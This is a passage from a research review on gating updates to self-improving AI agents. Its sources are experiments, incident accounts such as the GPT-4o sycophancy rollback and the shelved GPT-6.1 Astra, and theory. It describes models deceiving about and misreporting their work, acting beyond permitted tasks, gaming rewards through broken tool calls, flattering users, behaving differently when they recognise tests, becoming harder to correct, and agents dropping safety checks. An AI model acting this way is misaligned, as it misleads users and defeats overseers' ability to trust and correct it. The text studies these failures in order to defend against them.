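- The agent attempts 14 held-out tasks with and without the skill, and its success rate must not fall.
- A language model looks for invented facts, contradictions and unsafe advice.
- The gate then builds the active collection one skill at a time, adding a skill only if the collection as a whole performs better with it.

The last check exists because two skills can each be harmless alone and conflict when the agent reads both.

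| Round | Success when the agent keeps every skill | Skills in use | Success with the gate | Skills in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 35 | 52% | 5 |
| 2 | 60% | 68 | 58% | 15 |
| 3 | 62% | 105 | 62% | 25 |
| 4 | 52% | 141 | 68% | 30 |
| 5 | 50% | 179 | 72% | 37 |

An agent with three handwritten skills and no learning solved 46% of tasks. Removing the held-out replays from the gate lowered the gated agent's final score by 10 points, removing the joint selection lowered it by 8, removing the model's review by 4, and removing the format check by 2.

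The 22-point gap in round 5 probably exaggerates the benefit. The agent wrote its skills while working on the same 50 tasks that produced these scores. The 95% interval for each score is about 30 points wide, and the table follows only one sequence of rounds for each version. The gate also reuses its 14 held-out tasks, and the winner's curse study found large overstatements with small, reused sets like this.

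Gains on new tasks are smaller. On 25 held-out tasks from the same benchmark, the gated skills raised success from 32% to 44%, or three more tasks, but Shang and colleagues report no ungated score for comparison. On 200 simpler command-line problems, the gated agent solved 69.0%, the ungated one 65.5% and the one with handwritten skills 57.5%. They argue that bad skills do less harm on short tasks. That may be true, but the gated agent's 3.5-point lead over the ungated one could also be chance.

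They also tested whether deleting bad skills afterwards would repair the ungated agent. Removing the eight skills they identified as harmful raised its success rate from 50.0% to 51.7%. Removing every later skill that the agent had written while it could see one of those eight raised it to 56.7%, still below the peak of 62.3%. In one case, a faulty skill about version-control conflicts had led to two more, which kept causing failures after the first was removed.

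Shang and colleagues call this contamination irreversible, but their experiment doesn't establish that. They removed skills from the final collection and didn't restore the complete collection from round 3. Restoring it should bring back roughly the earlier performance, though the agent would lose everything it had learned since. Their result is another reason to roll back the whole state, and it also supports recording which skills the agent was reading when it wrote each new one. Chen and colleagues found little research on repairing skills derived from contaminated ones, or on whether a repair lasts once the agent starts learning again.

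Two other sources report better task performance with checks of this kind. *SkillCommit* (2026) lets an agent apply a skill more widely only after the broader version has worked on the cases it came from. This check can't guarantee that the broader version will work on new cases. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey, mentions two systems in which task success fell when their developers switched off the gate. Statistical gates such as PACE have had more mixed effects on task performance.

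No equally direct comparison exists for safety. Shang and colleagues' gate checks for unsafe advice, but they measured only task success. SAHOO had no version without safeguards, and the only evidence for Soni's release gates comes from his own tests. An obvious experiment would be to repeat Shao and colleagues' memory study with a gate that includes refusal probes, and measure both harmful replies and ordinary coding performance.

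### The GPT-4o update that passed its tests

Companies test updates on far more people than these experiments involve, but their accounts usually describe one release with no control group. Readers can learn from these accounts how a gate failed or what it blocked, but not what would have happened under a different gate.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of the main models in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. On 29 April, OpenAI's statement *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* announced that the company was withdrawing the update. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

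OpenAI's staff trained and released the GPT-4o update, so the model hadn't updated itself. But they trained it partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it carried the same risk as the imaginary CodeBot. OpenAI later explained that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. User ratings sometimes favour agreeable replies and had probably made the problem worse.

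Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, felt that its behaviour was "slightly off". OpenAI released it anyway, and later concluded that the testers had noticed a problem that its other checks had missed. By its account, the evaluations weren't broad or deep enough to detect sycophancy, and the A/B tests lacked the right signals. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) thought the company's biggest mistake was to trust the automated results over the testers.

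The A/B test was also a poor check on the training, because both relied on whether users liked the replies. A model that has learned to please people at the expense of honesty can do well on both, so the favourable A/B result adds little evidence.

OpenAI said it would formally consider hallucination, deception, reliability and personality in its safety reviews, and that concerns about any of these could block a release even when the measurements looked good. It also promised to let users opt in to testing models in an "alpha" phase, give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision, and improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests. The power to block is the most important change, because testers had raised a concern in April and that did not stop the release.

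### The GPT-6.1 Astra decision

Seventeen months later, OpenAI did stop a release because of internal tests. On 28 September 2026, it said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), drawing partly on a Wall Street Journal report, reports that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor and in some tests didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended, without checking back, to go beyond the tasks it was permitted to do.

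OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, giving up a model that was expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that safety and alignment always involve a trade-off, and that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and reporting its work to users.

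In 2025 OpenAI had no adequate measure of the behaviour that went wrong, and the people who noticed it couldn't stop the release. In 2026 the company tested for the relevant behaviour and treated a poor result as enough reason to hold the model back. That is how a gate should work, but the case doesn't show that the changes OpenAI made after GPT-4o caused the difference. The company was also under heavy scrutiny by then, partly because one of its experimental models had accessed an Australian health database.

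Outsiders also can't easily judge how strict the decision was, because the public account gives no pass mark, failure rates or number of tests. Nobody can measure how much harm the decision prevented, because the model was withheld and its behavior in public was never observed.

### Composer's check before each release

A gate for a system that learns continuously has to make such decisions much more often. Cursor's coding model, Composer, learns from live use. Cursor says it tests every new version on a set of evaluations, including its own CursorBench, and releases the version if there are no significant regressions. A cycle of about five hours could mean up to 1,750 decisions a year. Even if only one version in 100 were harmful and the gate caught 90% of those, one or two would still reach users each year.

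Cursor's account includes faults that appeared in live use. Besides learning to put off risky edits by asking questions, Composer learned to produce broken tool calls because these let it avoid negative rewards, as daily.dev notes in a summary of the company's post. The check may still have stopped other bad versions. But the improvements Cursor reports come from A/B tests of Composer's retraining, which don't compare releases made with and without the check.

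## What can a probe-based gate miss?

A gate measures how a candidate behaves on the existing probes with its current model and safeguards, so it misses harmful changes that don't affect those results.

Suppose the online shop's assistant has two instructions that stop it from refunding strangers. One tells it to match the order number to the customer's account, and the other tells it to ask for the delivery postcode. Either is enough by itself. The assistant proposes deleting the postcode instruction. Every identity probe still passes, because the order-number check stops the same strangers, and honest customers get their refunds one message sooner. The test results improve and the gate accepts the change, which leaves the shop with one safeguard instead of two.

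So and colleagues call this gradual loss of backup safeguards "masked erosion". A deletion is masked if the remaining safeguards still block the harm.

### The safety margin

So and colleagues measure what a masked deletion takes away. Let T be the safeguards in a harness, and h(T) the share of trap tasks on which the agent does harm with those safeguards in place. They call T protected if h(T) is at most 5%, and they call a single safeguard sufficient if it protects the harness alone. The safety margin of a protected harness is the fewest further deletions that would expose harm:

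m(T) = min { |T \ T′| : T′ ⊆ T and h(T′) > 0.05 }.

The shop starts with two sufficient safeguards and no others, so its margin is 2. Deleting one lowers the margin to 1 but doesn't change the measured harm. Deleting the second would expose the harm, and only then could the identity probes detect a problem.

One of the study's two test environments has the same structure. In AppWorld, a simulated set of apps, an agent keeps notes containing login details. In each trap task, one of these notes holds a working login that belongs to somebody else and that the task doesn't require. Four written safeguards discourage the agent from using it. A label on each note names its owner. A matching rule allows a noted login only if it is the same as the user's own. An account check comes after login, and a general caution tells the agent to use only the requester's credentials. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash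 as the agent's model, So and colleagues measured harm for all 16 combinations, including these:

| Safeguards present | Trap tasks with harm |
|---|---|
| All four | 0% |
| All except the owner label | 0.8% |
| All except the matching rule | 0% |
| Account check and general caution | 5.8% |
| Owner label only | 0% |
| Matching rule only | 0.8% |
| General caution only | 16.7% |
| Account check only | 41.7% |
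| None | 69.2% |

The owner label and the matching rule are each sufficient. Removing both leaves 5.8% harm, just over the limit, so the full harness has a margin of 2. (With a limit of 10%, it would have a margin of 3.)

The candidate is still protected after a masked deletion, so the deletion can add harm on at most 5% of trap tasks. The chance that k trap tasks reveal any new harm is therefore at most 1 − 0.95ᵏ, or 19% for four tasks. In practice, masked deletions added harm on about 1.6% of trap tasks, which four tasks would reveal only 6% of the time. For a deletion that adds harm on 0.8% of them, an 80% chance of detection would take about 200 trap tasks. Even then, the test would detect the small increase in harm but not the lost backup.

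### What the deletion experiments found

The second environment, OpsSim, simulates a computer operations service. The agent receives tickets to clear out old cache or lock entries, and in the trap tasks its notes include a suggested shortcut that would also delete an entry still in use. OpsSim's four safeguards are instructions to stay within the ticket's scope, ask the owner before deleting, use administrator rights only when needed, and do a trial run before any broad deletion.

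So and colleagues ran 411 improvement loops under ten gate rules. Most loops lasted eight rounds and used 40 tasks per decision, about four of them traps. In 393 of the loops, the researchers planted a proposal each round to delete one randomly chosen safeguard, and the gate decided whether to allow it. In the other 18, a language model rewrote the harness freely.

In AppWorld, the safeguards had little effect on ordinary task success, so many of the results were due to chance. The greedy gate accepted 48% of the proposed deletions. Five of its six loops ended unprotected, and four of those had no safeguards left. A paired significance test accepted only 4% of deletions, and none of its six loops ended unprotected. Gates that measured only task success accepted 32 deletions that left the harness protected, and none of the 114 trap tasks in the batches for those decisions showed new harm.

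The paired test protected the safeguards mainly by rejecting almost everything. It would accept a real improvement of 7.5 points only 8% of the time. A masked deletion also gets a new chance to pass in every round. The researchers project a 19% probability that a loop is unprotected after 64 rounds, and 77% after 200.

### Why a more sensitive test can make this worse

A significance test blocks the deletion of a safeguard when the higher score is due to luck, but not when the safeguard makes tasks harder and deleting it produces a real gain. When OpsSim limited the agent to three steps per ticket, the agent solved 30% of ordinary tasks with all four safeguards and 100% with none. The paired test correctly detected that deletions raised success, and 7 of the 12 loops that used it ended unprotected.

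The researchers then varied how much one safeguard reduced task success. They allowed four steps, enough for the safeguards not to reduce success on their own, but had the owner sometimes fail to answer when the agent asked permission to delete. When this lowered task success by 15 percentage points, all six harnesses stayed protected in loops with 20-task batches, but all six lost protection in loops with 40-task batches.

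A simple calculation explains the difference. At the 5% level, the paired test accepts a candidate with five wins and no losses, since that has a 3.1% probability by chance (0.5⁵). Four wins and no losses aren't enough. Suppose that deleting a safeguard turns a fixed share of failures into successes and never causes a new failure. The chance that the gate accepts the deletion is then the chance of at least five such successes in the batch:

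| Task success lost to the safeguard | 20 tasks | 40 tasks | 120 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | Under 0.1% | 0.7% | 29% |
| 8 points | 2% | 21% | 97% |
| 15 points | 17% | 74% | Over 99.9% |

These probabilities are for one proposal, and a loop may propose the same deletion again. A larger batch makes the gate better at detecting small gains in task success, including gains from removing a safeguard, but it still doesn't measure what the safeguard was for. The shop would have this problem if it tripled its ordinary delivery questions but left its identity tests unchanged.

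The experiments with 120-task batches also support this. The paired gate failed on five of six harnesses when the safeguard lowered the score by about 3 points, and again when it lowered it by about 8. With 40-task batches, the gate had failed on none at 3 points and one at 8. But the larger batches drew repeatedly from a pool of only 60 ordinary tasks. Counting each task once would have reversed 4 of the 10 acceptances, so these runs are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its exact size.

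### When the model changes

Losing one safeguard may do no harm until the others stop working, and a change of model can weaken several at once. This could happen when an operator reuses a harness with a cheaper model, or when a supplier updates the model it rents out.

One AppWorld loop used a stricter gate that rejected a candidate if any trap task in the batch showed new harm. The gate accepted three deletions, which left only the matching rule. The final harness misused credentials in 2.5% of runs with DeepSeek, below the researchers' limit, but in 57.5% of runs with the weaker Qwen3-30B. Two stronger models stayed at or below 5%.

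Qwen3-30B relied mainly on the owner label, which DeepSeek could do without. Harnesses that kept the label and at least one other safeguard led to misuse in 2 of 200 runs. Misuse occurred in 9 of 40 runs with the label alone and in 89 of 200 without the label. Two safeguards that are interchangeable for one model may therefore not be interchangeable for another.

Each row below summarises six AppWorld loops that used DeepSeek:

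| Gate | Loops that became unprotected | Average final margin | Misuse with Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 5 | 0.33 | 48% |
| Greedy, plus trap tasks in each batch | 1 | 0.83 | 40% |
| Greedy, plus 120 harm tests of each version | 0 | 1.17 | 21% |
| Greedy, plus tests with each safeguard removed | 0 | 1.33 | 4% |
| Paired significance test | 0 | 1.83 | 0.4% |

The 120 harm tests kept every harness protected with DeepSeek, but five of the six ended with a margin of only 1. The researchers project that a semantic floor would also prevent exposure but let the margin settle at 1 if it tested only the complete candidate.

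These figures are less alarming for capable replacement models. Qwen3-30B solved only about 5% of ordinary AppWorld tasks, so few operators would choose it for this work. Among harnesses that were still protected with DeepSeek, the paired and unpaired gates differed by an average of only 2.5 points on the two stronger models. Operators should still repeat the harm tests whenever the underlying model changes, even if the harness has not.

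### Freezing the safeguards or testing without them

So and colleagues tested two remedies that protect the backups directly.

The simpler one freezes the safety text. The loop can edit everything else, but the gate always restores those passages. In four of the loops where a language model wrote its own changes, the final harnesses with frozen safety text solved 72.5% of ordinary tasks, compared with 60% for the greedy gate and 40% at the start. They caused no harm with DeepSeek, and misuse with Qwen3-30B was 1.9%. In OpsSim with three steps, freezing only the instruction to ask the owner kept all six loops protected. This lowered task success by only about 5 points, because the loop could still delete the surrounding safeguards that reduced it.

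Freezing the safety text requires someone to identify it correctly, and it protects the wording rather than the effect. One of the four loops added a tip elsewhere in the harness that discouraged extra account checks, which gave the agent a reason to ignore the frozen instruction to make them.

The other remedy tests copies of the candidate, each with a different safeguard removed, and accepts the candidate only if every copy stays protected. If the candidate has four safeguards, the gate tests four copies on 30 trap tasks each, or 120 runs. At the shop, this test would reject the deletion of the postcode instruction, because the candidate would have only the order-number check left, and removing that would let strangers get refunds.

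In AppWorld, this gate kept all six loops protected with no loss of task success compared with the greedy gate. In three-step OpsSim it also protected all six, but their task success was 35 points lower because the gate kept three safeguards that reduced it. A test of 30 tasks is also small enough that a weakened copy that does harm on 10% of trap tasks would still pass 18% of the time, by showing at most one failure.

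A remove-one gate, which removes whole safeguards, doesn't test changes to their wording. A language model that could freely rewrite the harness and was told to make it cheaper rarely deleted a safeguard outright. One rewrite told the agent to check an account's owner only if it was already unsure who owned the login. When used as the only safeguard, the new wording led to misuse in 63% of runs, compared with 38% for the original. The gate let the model weaken the matching rule in all three loops where it could rewrite freely.

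The harm can also come from text that nobody has labelled as a safeguard. So and colleagues ran GEPA, an existing program that improves prompts, three times on AppWorld and scored it only on task success. All three final harnesses kept the credential rules word for word, but in two of them GEPA had turned the template for stored notes into an instruction to log in with the saved details. The rules still prevented harm with DeepSeek, but with Qwen3-30B these two harnesses misused credentials in 2 and 5 of 40 runs. The original harness never did so in 80 runs.

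The study doesn't estimate how often any of this happens in deployed systems. The researchers planted most of the deletions, tested two environments with one kind of harm each, and chose harms that the model didn't avoid by itself. Elsewhere, strong models often behaved well without the written rule. In a simulated shop, for example, DeepSeek asked for confirmation before all 136 changes to customer records even after the researchers deleted the instruction to ask. The researchers registered their predictions in advance, and 113 of 177 held. Of the 14 tests behind the main claims, 7 met their registered prediction, and none of the misses reversed a claim.

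### Updates that are harmful only together

A masked deletion removes protection without any immediate effect. Additions can cause a similar problem if two accepted changes are harmless on their own but conflict later.

Suppose that in March the shop's assistant gains a tool that tells anyone with a tracking number the parcel's destination postcode. A postcode reveals little, and the feature saves people from waiting at the wrong address. In May the assistant starts to accept a postcode as proof that an order belongs to the customer. This is safe as long as strangers can't find the postcode. Together, the two changes let anyone with a tracking number look up the postcode and then claim the refund.

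Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, looked for such cases among updates to an agent's memory, prompts, skills and tools. The updates came from existing self-improvement methods and were not designed as attacks. For each pair of updates, the researchers ran the same request four times: with neither update, with each one alone and with both. They considered only pairs where the original agent was safe and each update was safe and useful on its own. They then examined the agent's actions to confirm that a failure came from the combination.

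There were 43 failures: 22 among 157 eligible cases in AgentDojo's banking environment, 2 among 11 in Agent-SafetyBench and 19 among 1,243 in Agent Security Bench. Another 18 failures needed three updates. In those cases each update was safe alone and so was every pair, so an operator who tested all the pairs would have missed them.

The experiments show that the problem can arise without an attacker, but the failure rates, from 1.5% to 18%, aren't estimates of how common it is in working systems. All 600 AgentDojo cases, for example, came from variants of one refund calculation combined with a single memory update, nine prompt updates and one tool, so many of the failures probably share a cause. All the experiments also used one model, Qwen3-32B.

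A gate that tests the whole candidate tests the new update together with the old ones. But at the shop, it would find the problem in May only if a probe asked for a postcode and then used it to claim a refund. If the tracking tool and the identity check had separate probes, the candidate could pass both sets. Shang and colleagues' gate, which builds a collection of skills one at a time, has the same limit, since it can reject only the bad combinations that its tasks expose.

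Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. If memory, prompts and tools each have n versions or entries, the number of combinations that mix at least two of these parts is

3n² + n³.

With ten of each, that is 1,300. One more memory entry adds another 120.

Zhang and colleagues therefore check combinations while the agent runs. Their system maps groups of components that have interacted or plausibly could. When an action brings together all the components in a group, the system checks the action before it takes effect. This reduced the AgentDojo failures from 22 to 2 and required checking about a third of actions. Checking every action left one failure but added 104 seconds per task, compared with 33 for the selective checks. Retesting the whole harness after each update left six failures.

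The monitor checked for safety violations using each benchmark's own definition of one. A live system usually has no such definition, so the monitor would probably catch fewer failures there. The monitor also depends on another language model to select which new combinations are plausible enough to watch.

### Behaviour that the probes do not trigger

After a single update, a model can also behave well on every probe and badly under conditions that the suite leaves out. Researchers have found that training a language model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect they call emergent misalignment. Mixing in harmless training data can appear to fix the problem, but *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that it may remain hidden until a prompt resembles the data that caused it.

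In one case, only 5% of the training examples contained insecure code. The model still showed misaligned behaviour when a prompt asked it to format its answer as a Python string, which made the request look more like a programming task. This matters for a self-updating system because its training data will usually mix a few bad examples with many good ones. Another training method, inoculation prompting, reduced the hidden misalignment under some conditions but didn't remove it.

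More probes of the same kind would not help here. The 3/n bound applies only to the population from which the probes came, so 3,000 ordinary questions cannot detect a failure that occurs only with code formatting. However, the operator knows what data the update was trained on and can use this to choose new probes. If the shop's assistant was trained on spreadsheets of old refund cases, the gate could repeat its refusal and identity probes in spreadsheet form. It could do the same for any other unusual format, language or customer group in the data. This would still miss triggers that nobody recognises as distinctive.

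An agent can learn a bad habit from the benchmark used to test it. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on agents that rewrite their own improvement procedure. Some benchmark tasks used websites with self-signed certificates, which programs normally reject because they can't confirm who runs the site. The agent added a lasting instruction to skip the certificate check. Later versions inherited it and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after more rounds of improvement on a clean benchmark. A gate that counted solved tasks would have favored the instruction on the contaminated tasks and given no signal to remove it on the clean ones.

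### When a model recognises the test

A probe-based gate can miss behaviour that appears only when a model doesn't think it is being tested. In Williams and colleagues' study, GPT-5.2 recognised almost all traditional evaluations as tests. Recognising a test doesn't prove that a model behaves differently during it, but Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues as evidence that a model can appear aligned under evaluation while pursuing different objectives elsewhere.

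If a model behaves differently when it recognises a probe, a larger suite doesn't remove the error. Suppose the shop's assistant recognised 99% of its 300 probes and was more careful on those. Only three probes would show how it treats real customers. With 3,000 probes there would be 30, but the operator wouldn't know which ones they were.

The gate could even encourage this behaviour without the assistant intending it, since a change that helps only on messages that look like probes still raises the score. A shadow run gives the assistant fewer clues that it is being tested. A large gap between its results on probes and on similar real requests is therefore a reason to distrust the probes, though the requests may also differ in other ways.

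### A system that no longer responds to correction

Every check so far tests what a system does now. In their position paper on agent safety, Wang and colleagues argue that a gate should also test whether people can still correct the system later. A candidate may apply a correction only in the one case where it received it and behave as before in all others, and its current test scores would still look fine.

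They propose, so far mainly on theoretical grounds, testing how strongly a candidate responds to a fixed batch of corrections. The shop could do this in a sandbox by telling a copy of each candidate that staff, not the assistant, must now approve refunds for damaged goods, and then asking it about a broken lamp, a torn coat and a cracked phone case. If earlier versions applied the new rule to nearly all such cases and the candidate applies it only to lamps, the candidate has become harder to correct. The shop should then delete the sandbox copy so that the test doesn't teach the live assistant a false rule.

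### What theory says about limits

In an earlier paper, *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, the same three researchers (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) use a standard theory of learning to answer a more basic question about self-modification: when can a system that keeps changing itself still learn reliably from a limited number of examples?

The theory measures the capacity of a family of yes-or-no rules by its VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of cases for which the family can produce every possible pattern of answers. For example, consider the family of rules of the form "refund automatically if the order is under £x". For a single order, some values of x give yes and others give no. But for two orders of £20 and £40, no rule in the family can refund the £40 order and refuse the £20 one. The family's VC dimension is therefore 1.

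A self-modifying system can switch to new families of rules. The researchers call the set of all rules it could ever reach, through edits its own decision procedure would accept, the policy-reachable envelope, G. Their first theorem is that G is learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite. "Learnable" means that some fixed number of examples is enough, with high probability, to get close to the best rule in G, whatever the source of the examples.

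Their illustration is a program that fits curves to data and may add a term to its formula whenever this increases its own measure of success. Each extra term lets it fit the existing data at least as well. If nothing limits the number of terms, the program's capacity grows forever, and eventually no fixed amount of data can show whether a good fit reflects a real pattern. Limiting each version separately isn't enough, because the collection of all reachable versions could have unlimited capacity even if each version is simple.

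The second theorem describes a gate that avoids this. Before looking at the validation data, the operator fixes a family of permitted versions with capacity at most K. The gate then accepts a candidate only if it belongs to that family and its measured error is lower than the incumbent's by at least

2ε + τ.

Here ε is a margin large enough to cover the measurement error for every permitted version at once, and τ is the smallest real improvement worth having. The measured errors of the two versions can each be wrong by at most ε, so the true error must fall by at least τ. With n validation examples and a failure probability of δ, ε grows roughly in proportion to

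√[(K + ln(1/δ)) / n].

Each accepted edit removes at least τ of error, so the number of accepted edits is also limited. If τ is 1 point, a system that starts 10 points above the lowest possible error can accept at most ten edits.

This guarantee covers repeated use of the same validation set, which PACE's does not, but it demands much more evidence. Suppose the shop could list every permitted version of its assistant in advance, and there were 1,000 of them. A standard bound for a list of N versions is

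ε = √[ln(2N/δ) / (2n)].

With 300 probes and δ at 5%, ε is about 13 points, so a candidate would need a measured gain of more than 26 points. Reducing ε to 1 point would take about 53,000 probes.

The theorems require the examples to be independent random draws from a source that doesn't change, and the validation examples to be separate from the training ones. The loss must lie between fixed limits, and within each family the system must choose the rule that best fits its training data. The analysis changes one part of the system at a time, and the gate must stay fixed or change only in ways that preserve the capacity limit. The first assumption fails in the shop, because customers change their behaviour in response to the assistant. Wang and colleagues say that such settings need other statistical tools.

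The result doesn't mean that every self-modifying system will eventually fail. An assistant with a frozen model and a length limit on its instructions has an enormous but finite number of possible versions, so its capacity is finite too. The guarantee also covers the worst possible source of data, and large neural networks often generalise much better than worst-case results suggest. A practical gate should limit how much the system can add to itself relative to the amount of test data. That limit has to cover notes, tools and code together, because separate limits may not restrict their combinations. The researchers acknowledge that nobody yet has a good way to calculate such a limit for a real agent.

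A change that really improves average error can still cause a rare harm. Deleting the shop's postcode instruction could satisfy both conditions, because the shorter instructions would belong to the permitted family and average performance on customer requests would improve.

Another theoretical result addresses harmful changes directly. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) considers a gate that decides from evidence on which safe and unsafe changes overlap. Let δₙ be its chance of accepting an unsafe change at decision n, and Tₙ its chance of accepting a safe and useful one. The paper shows that

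Tₙ ≤ C × δₙ^β,

where C and β depend on the overlap. If the operator makes δₙ shrink fast enough to keep the total risk limited over an endless run, Tₙ has to shrink as well. For example, let δₙ be 0.05/n², and suppose that C is 2 and β is 0.8. Even if every proposal were safe and useful, the gate would accept fewer than one on average over the entire endless run.

Those values of C and β are invented, but the formula helps explain why the Statistical Gödel Machine, whose error budget shrinks at a similar rate, accepted so few updates. An operator can work around the limit by gathering better evidence, which reduces the overlap, or by planning for a finite run. When the number of decisions is fixed, the expected number of useful acceptances can keep growing with that number, though very slowly.

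The paper also proposes replacing classification with proof. If there is a limit to how much a system's behaviour can change for a given change in its weights, then a small enough step from a safe version must also be safe. *Empirical Validation of the Classification-Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026) tested both approaches. All 18 classifiers failed to meet the combined goal, including one that was perfectly accurate on its training data, while the proof-based gate allowed repeated changes. For language models, the researchers had to estimate the limit, so the guarantee holds only if the estimate is right. They used ten prompts to define safe behaviour in those tests.

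## Should the probes and evaluators change as the system improves?

A gate misses whatever its probes don't cover, so an operator who finds a gap will want to add probes. But changing the suite also changes what a pass means, so a system might appear to improve because the test got easier.

### The case for a fixed suite

A fixed suite lets the operator compare versions that are months apart. *Sports Agent* (2026) describes an assistant for sports data that revises its own prompts and skills. Its developers scored 30 successive versions on one test set. The score rose from 78.2 to 89.0, but version 19 had already reached 89.5, so the last 11 updates brought no net gain. The developers could not have seen this if they had replaced the test set halfway through.

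Changes to grading software can also alter the standard. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, re-graded saved conversations from τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents, without rerunning the agents. On the airline tasks, newer grading criteria changed 77 of 800 verdicts, in both directions. An announced correction to the banking tasks moved one model from ninth place to a tie for fifth. On the telecom tasks, the new software misread four files and lowered their scores by 59 to 82 points without reporting an error.

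People's standards shift too. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes 1.26 million blind votes on pairs of models that had not changed. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of votes for "both are bad" rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, and the same voters became harsher over time. The rate at which voters preferred the stronger model showed no trend in 2024, when most of the votes were cast. The online shop's staff could also become stricter between January and June, so they should sometimes relabel old replies to check.

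### Why a fixed suite wears out

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a test saturated when the best models score near the highest level observed and too close together to tell apart. Their index is

S = exp(−R²),

where R is the gap between the first and fifth models divided by the standard error of that gap. The index was at least 0.7 for 29 of the 60 benchmarks they examined. The four benchmarks with private test sets were no less saturated than the public ones, though four is too few to settle the question.

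The figure of 29 depends heavily on how they calculate the standard error. They treat a test of n questions as if it had only √n. Suppose the top model scores 92% on 10,000 questions and the fifth scores 90%. Their formula counts 100 questions and gives an index of 0.78, which is high saturation. Counting all 10,000 would give an index of almost zero. When they tried the full count, the order of the benchmarks barely changed, but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category.

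SWE-bench Verified, which supplied the software repairs for SEA's evaluation, is a recent example of a test that is no longer informative. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that many of the problems that models kept failing had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. As Akhtar and colleagues note, scores also increasingly reflected whether a model had seen the relevant code in training. A plateau or a rise in scores on such a test therefore doesn't show whether models have improved.

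Saturation matters less for safety probes. If every candidate passes all 20 of the shop's identity probes, the probes can't rank the candidates, but they can still detect an update that breaks the identity check. The operator should keep them unless candidates are passing for the wrong reason, such as having the answers in their notes.

New abilities are a stronger reason to change the suite. If the shop lets its assistant change delivery addresses, strangers might be able to redirect parcels, and none of the 300 original probes would detect it. *Small but Mighty* (2026) compared two test suites on revisions that GPT-5.4 made to parts of a coding agent. Some revisions changed the parts' behaviour and others preserved it. The agent's existing tests rejected 25.3% of the revisions that changed behaviour, while a suite designed to catch small alterations rejected 59.9%. The stricter suite also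 rejected 10 of 253 harmless revisions, and the existing tests rejected none.

### The Red Queen Gödel Machine

Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, let the evaluators improve along with the agents but hold them still for long enough to make comparisons meaningful. The name comes from a hypothesis in biology that species must keep evolving because their competitors do. Like the Darwin Gödel Machine, the program builds an archive of agents that edit their own code. Each entry in the archive also contains evaluators, which the agents can edit too. The search works as follows:

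1. The program freezes one evaluator of each kind, such as a code reviewer, for a set period. That evaluator scores all the agents during the period.
2. Meanwhile, the search produces edited evaluators as challengers. The program tests them on a fixed anchor set, such as research papers that people have already accepted or rejected.
3. At the end of the period, the program calculates a cautious score for the current evaluator and each challenger. A challenger takes over only if its score is the highest, and the current evaluator wins ties.
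4. After a replacement, the program erases every score that depended on the old evaluator. It keeps other results, such as those from running code, and the new evaluator rescores old work when the search returns to it.
5. The periods double in length, with comparisons after 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on evaluations.

Doubling the periods limits the amount of rescoring. In a search limited to 12,288 evaluations, the program does at most twice that many rescorings. If it rescored everything after every evaluation, it could need about 75 million rescorings.

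The cautious score is the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + S, 1 + F) distribution, where S and F are the numbers of anchors the evaluator judged correctly and incorrectly. Suppose the current evaluator is right on 90 of 100 anchors and a challenger is right on 19 of 20. The challenger has higher accuracy (95% against 90%) but a lower cautious score (about 79% against 84%), so the current evaluator stays.

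Under the rule Iacob and colleagues use, a challenger can replace the current evaluator on weak evidence. If both judge 100 anchors, a challenger with 91 correct answers replaces a current evaluator with 90, even though chance could easily explain the difference. Their blog post describes a stricter rule, in which a challenger wins only when they are fairly sure that it is better. A safety gate should compare the two evaluators on the same anchors and require stronger evidence than a one-answer lead.

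### What the evolving evaluators achieved

The researchers compared their system with a similar search whose evaluators never changed. On Polyglot, the set of programming exercises, they added an evolving code reviewer to the ordinary tests. The search with fixed evaluators used 1.35 to 1.72 times as many tokens, and its best agent solved 69.9% of held-out tasks, compared with 71.7% for the evolving system, a difference of only three tasks out of 166. On DeepSWE, a newer test of software engineering, the evolving system passed 23 tasks (82.1%) and the fixed one passed 21 (75.0%). Each method had only one main run per subject, so it is unclear how much these results would vary between runs.

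The largest gains were in writing research papers, which has no automatic test. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 21.8% of papers from the search with fixed evaluators. At a similar search cost, the panel accepted 38.8% of the evolving system's papers, 1.78 times the fixed-evaluator rate. The evolving system's best writer reached 40.5%, or 1.86 times that rate. One of the four reviewers came from the evolving system itself, and leaving it out lowers these ratios to about 1.64 and 1.70. No human experts judged the papers, so the writers may have become better at satisfying AI reviewers without doing better research.

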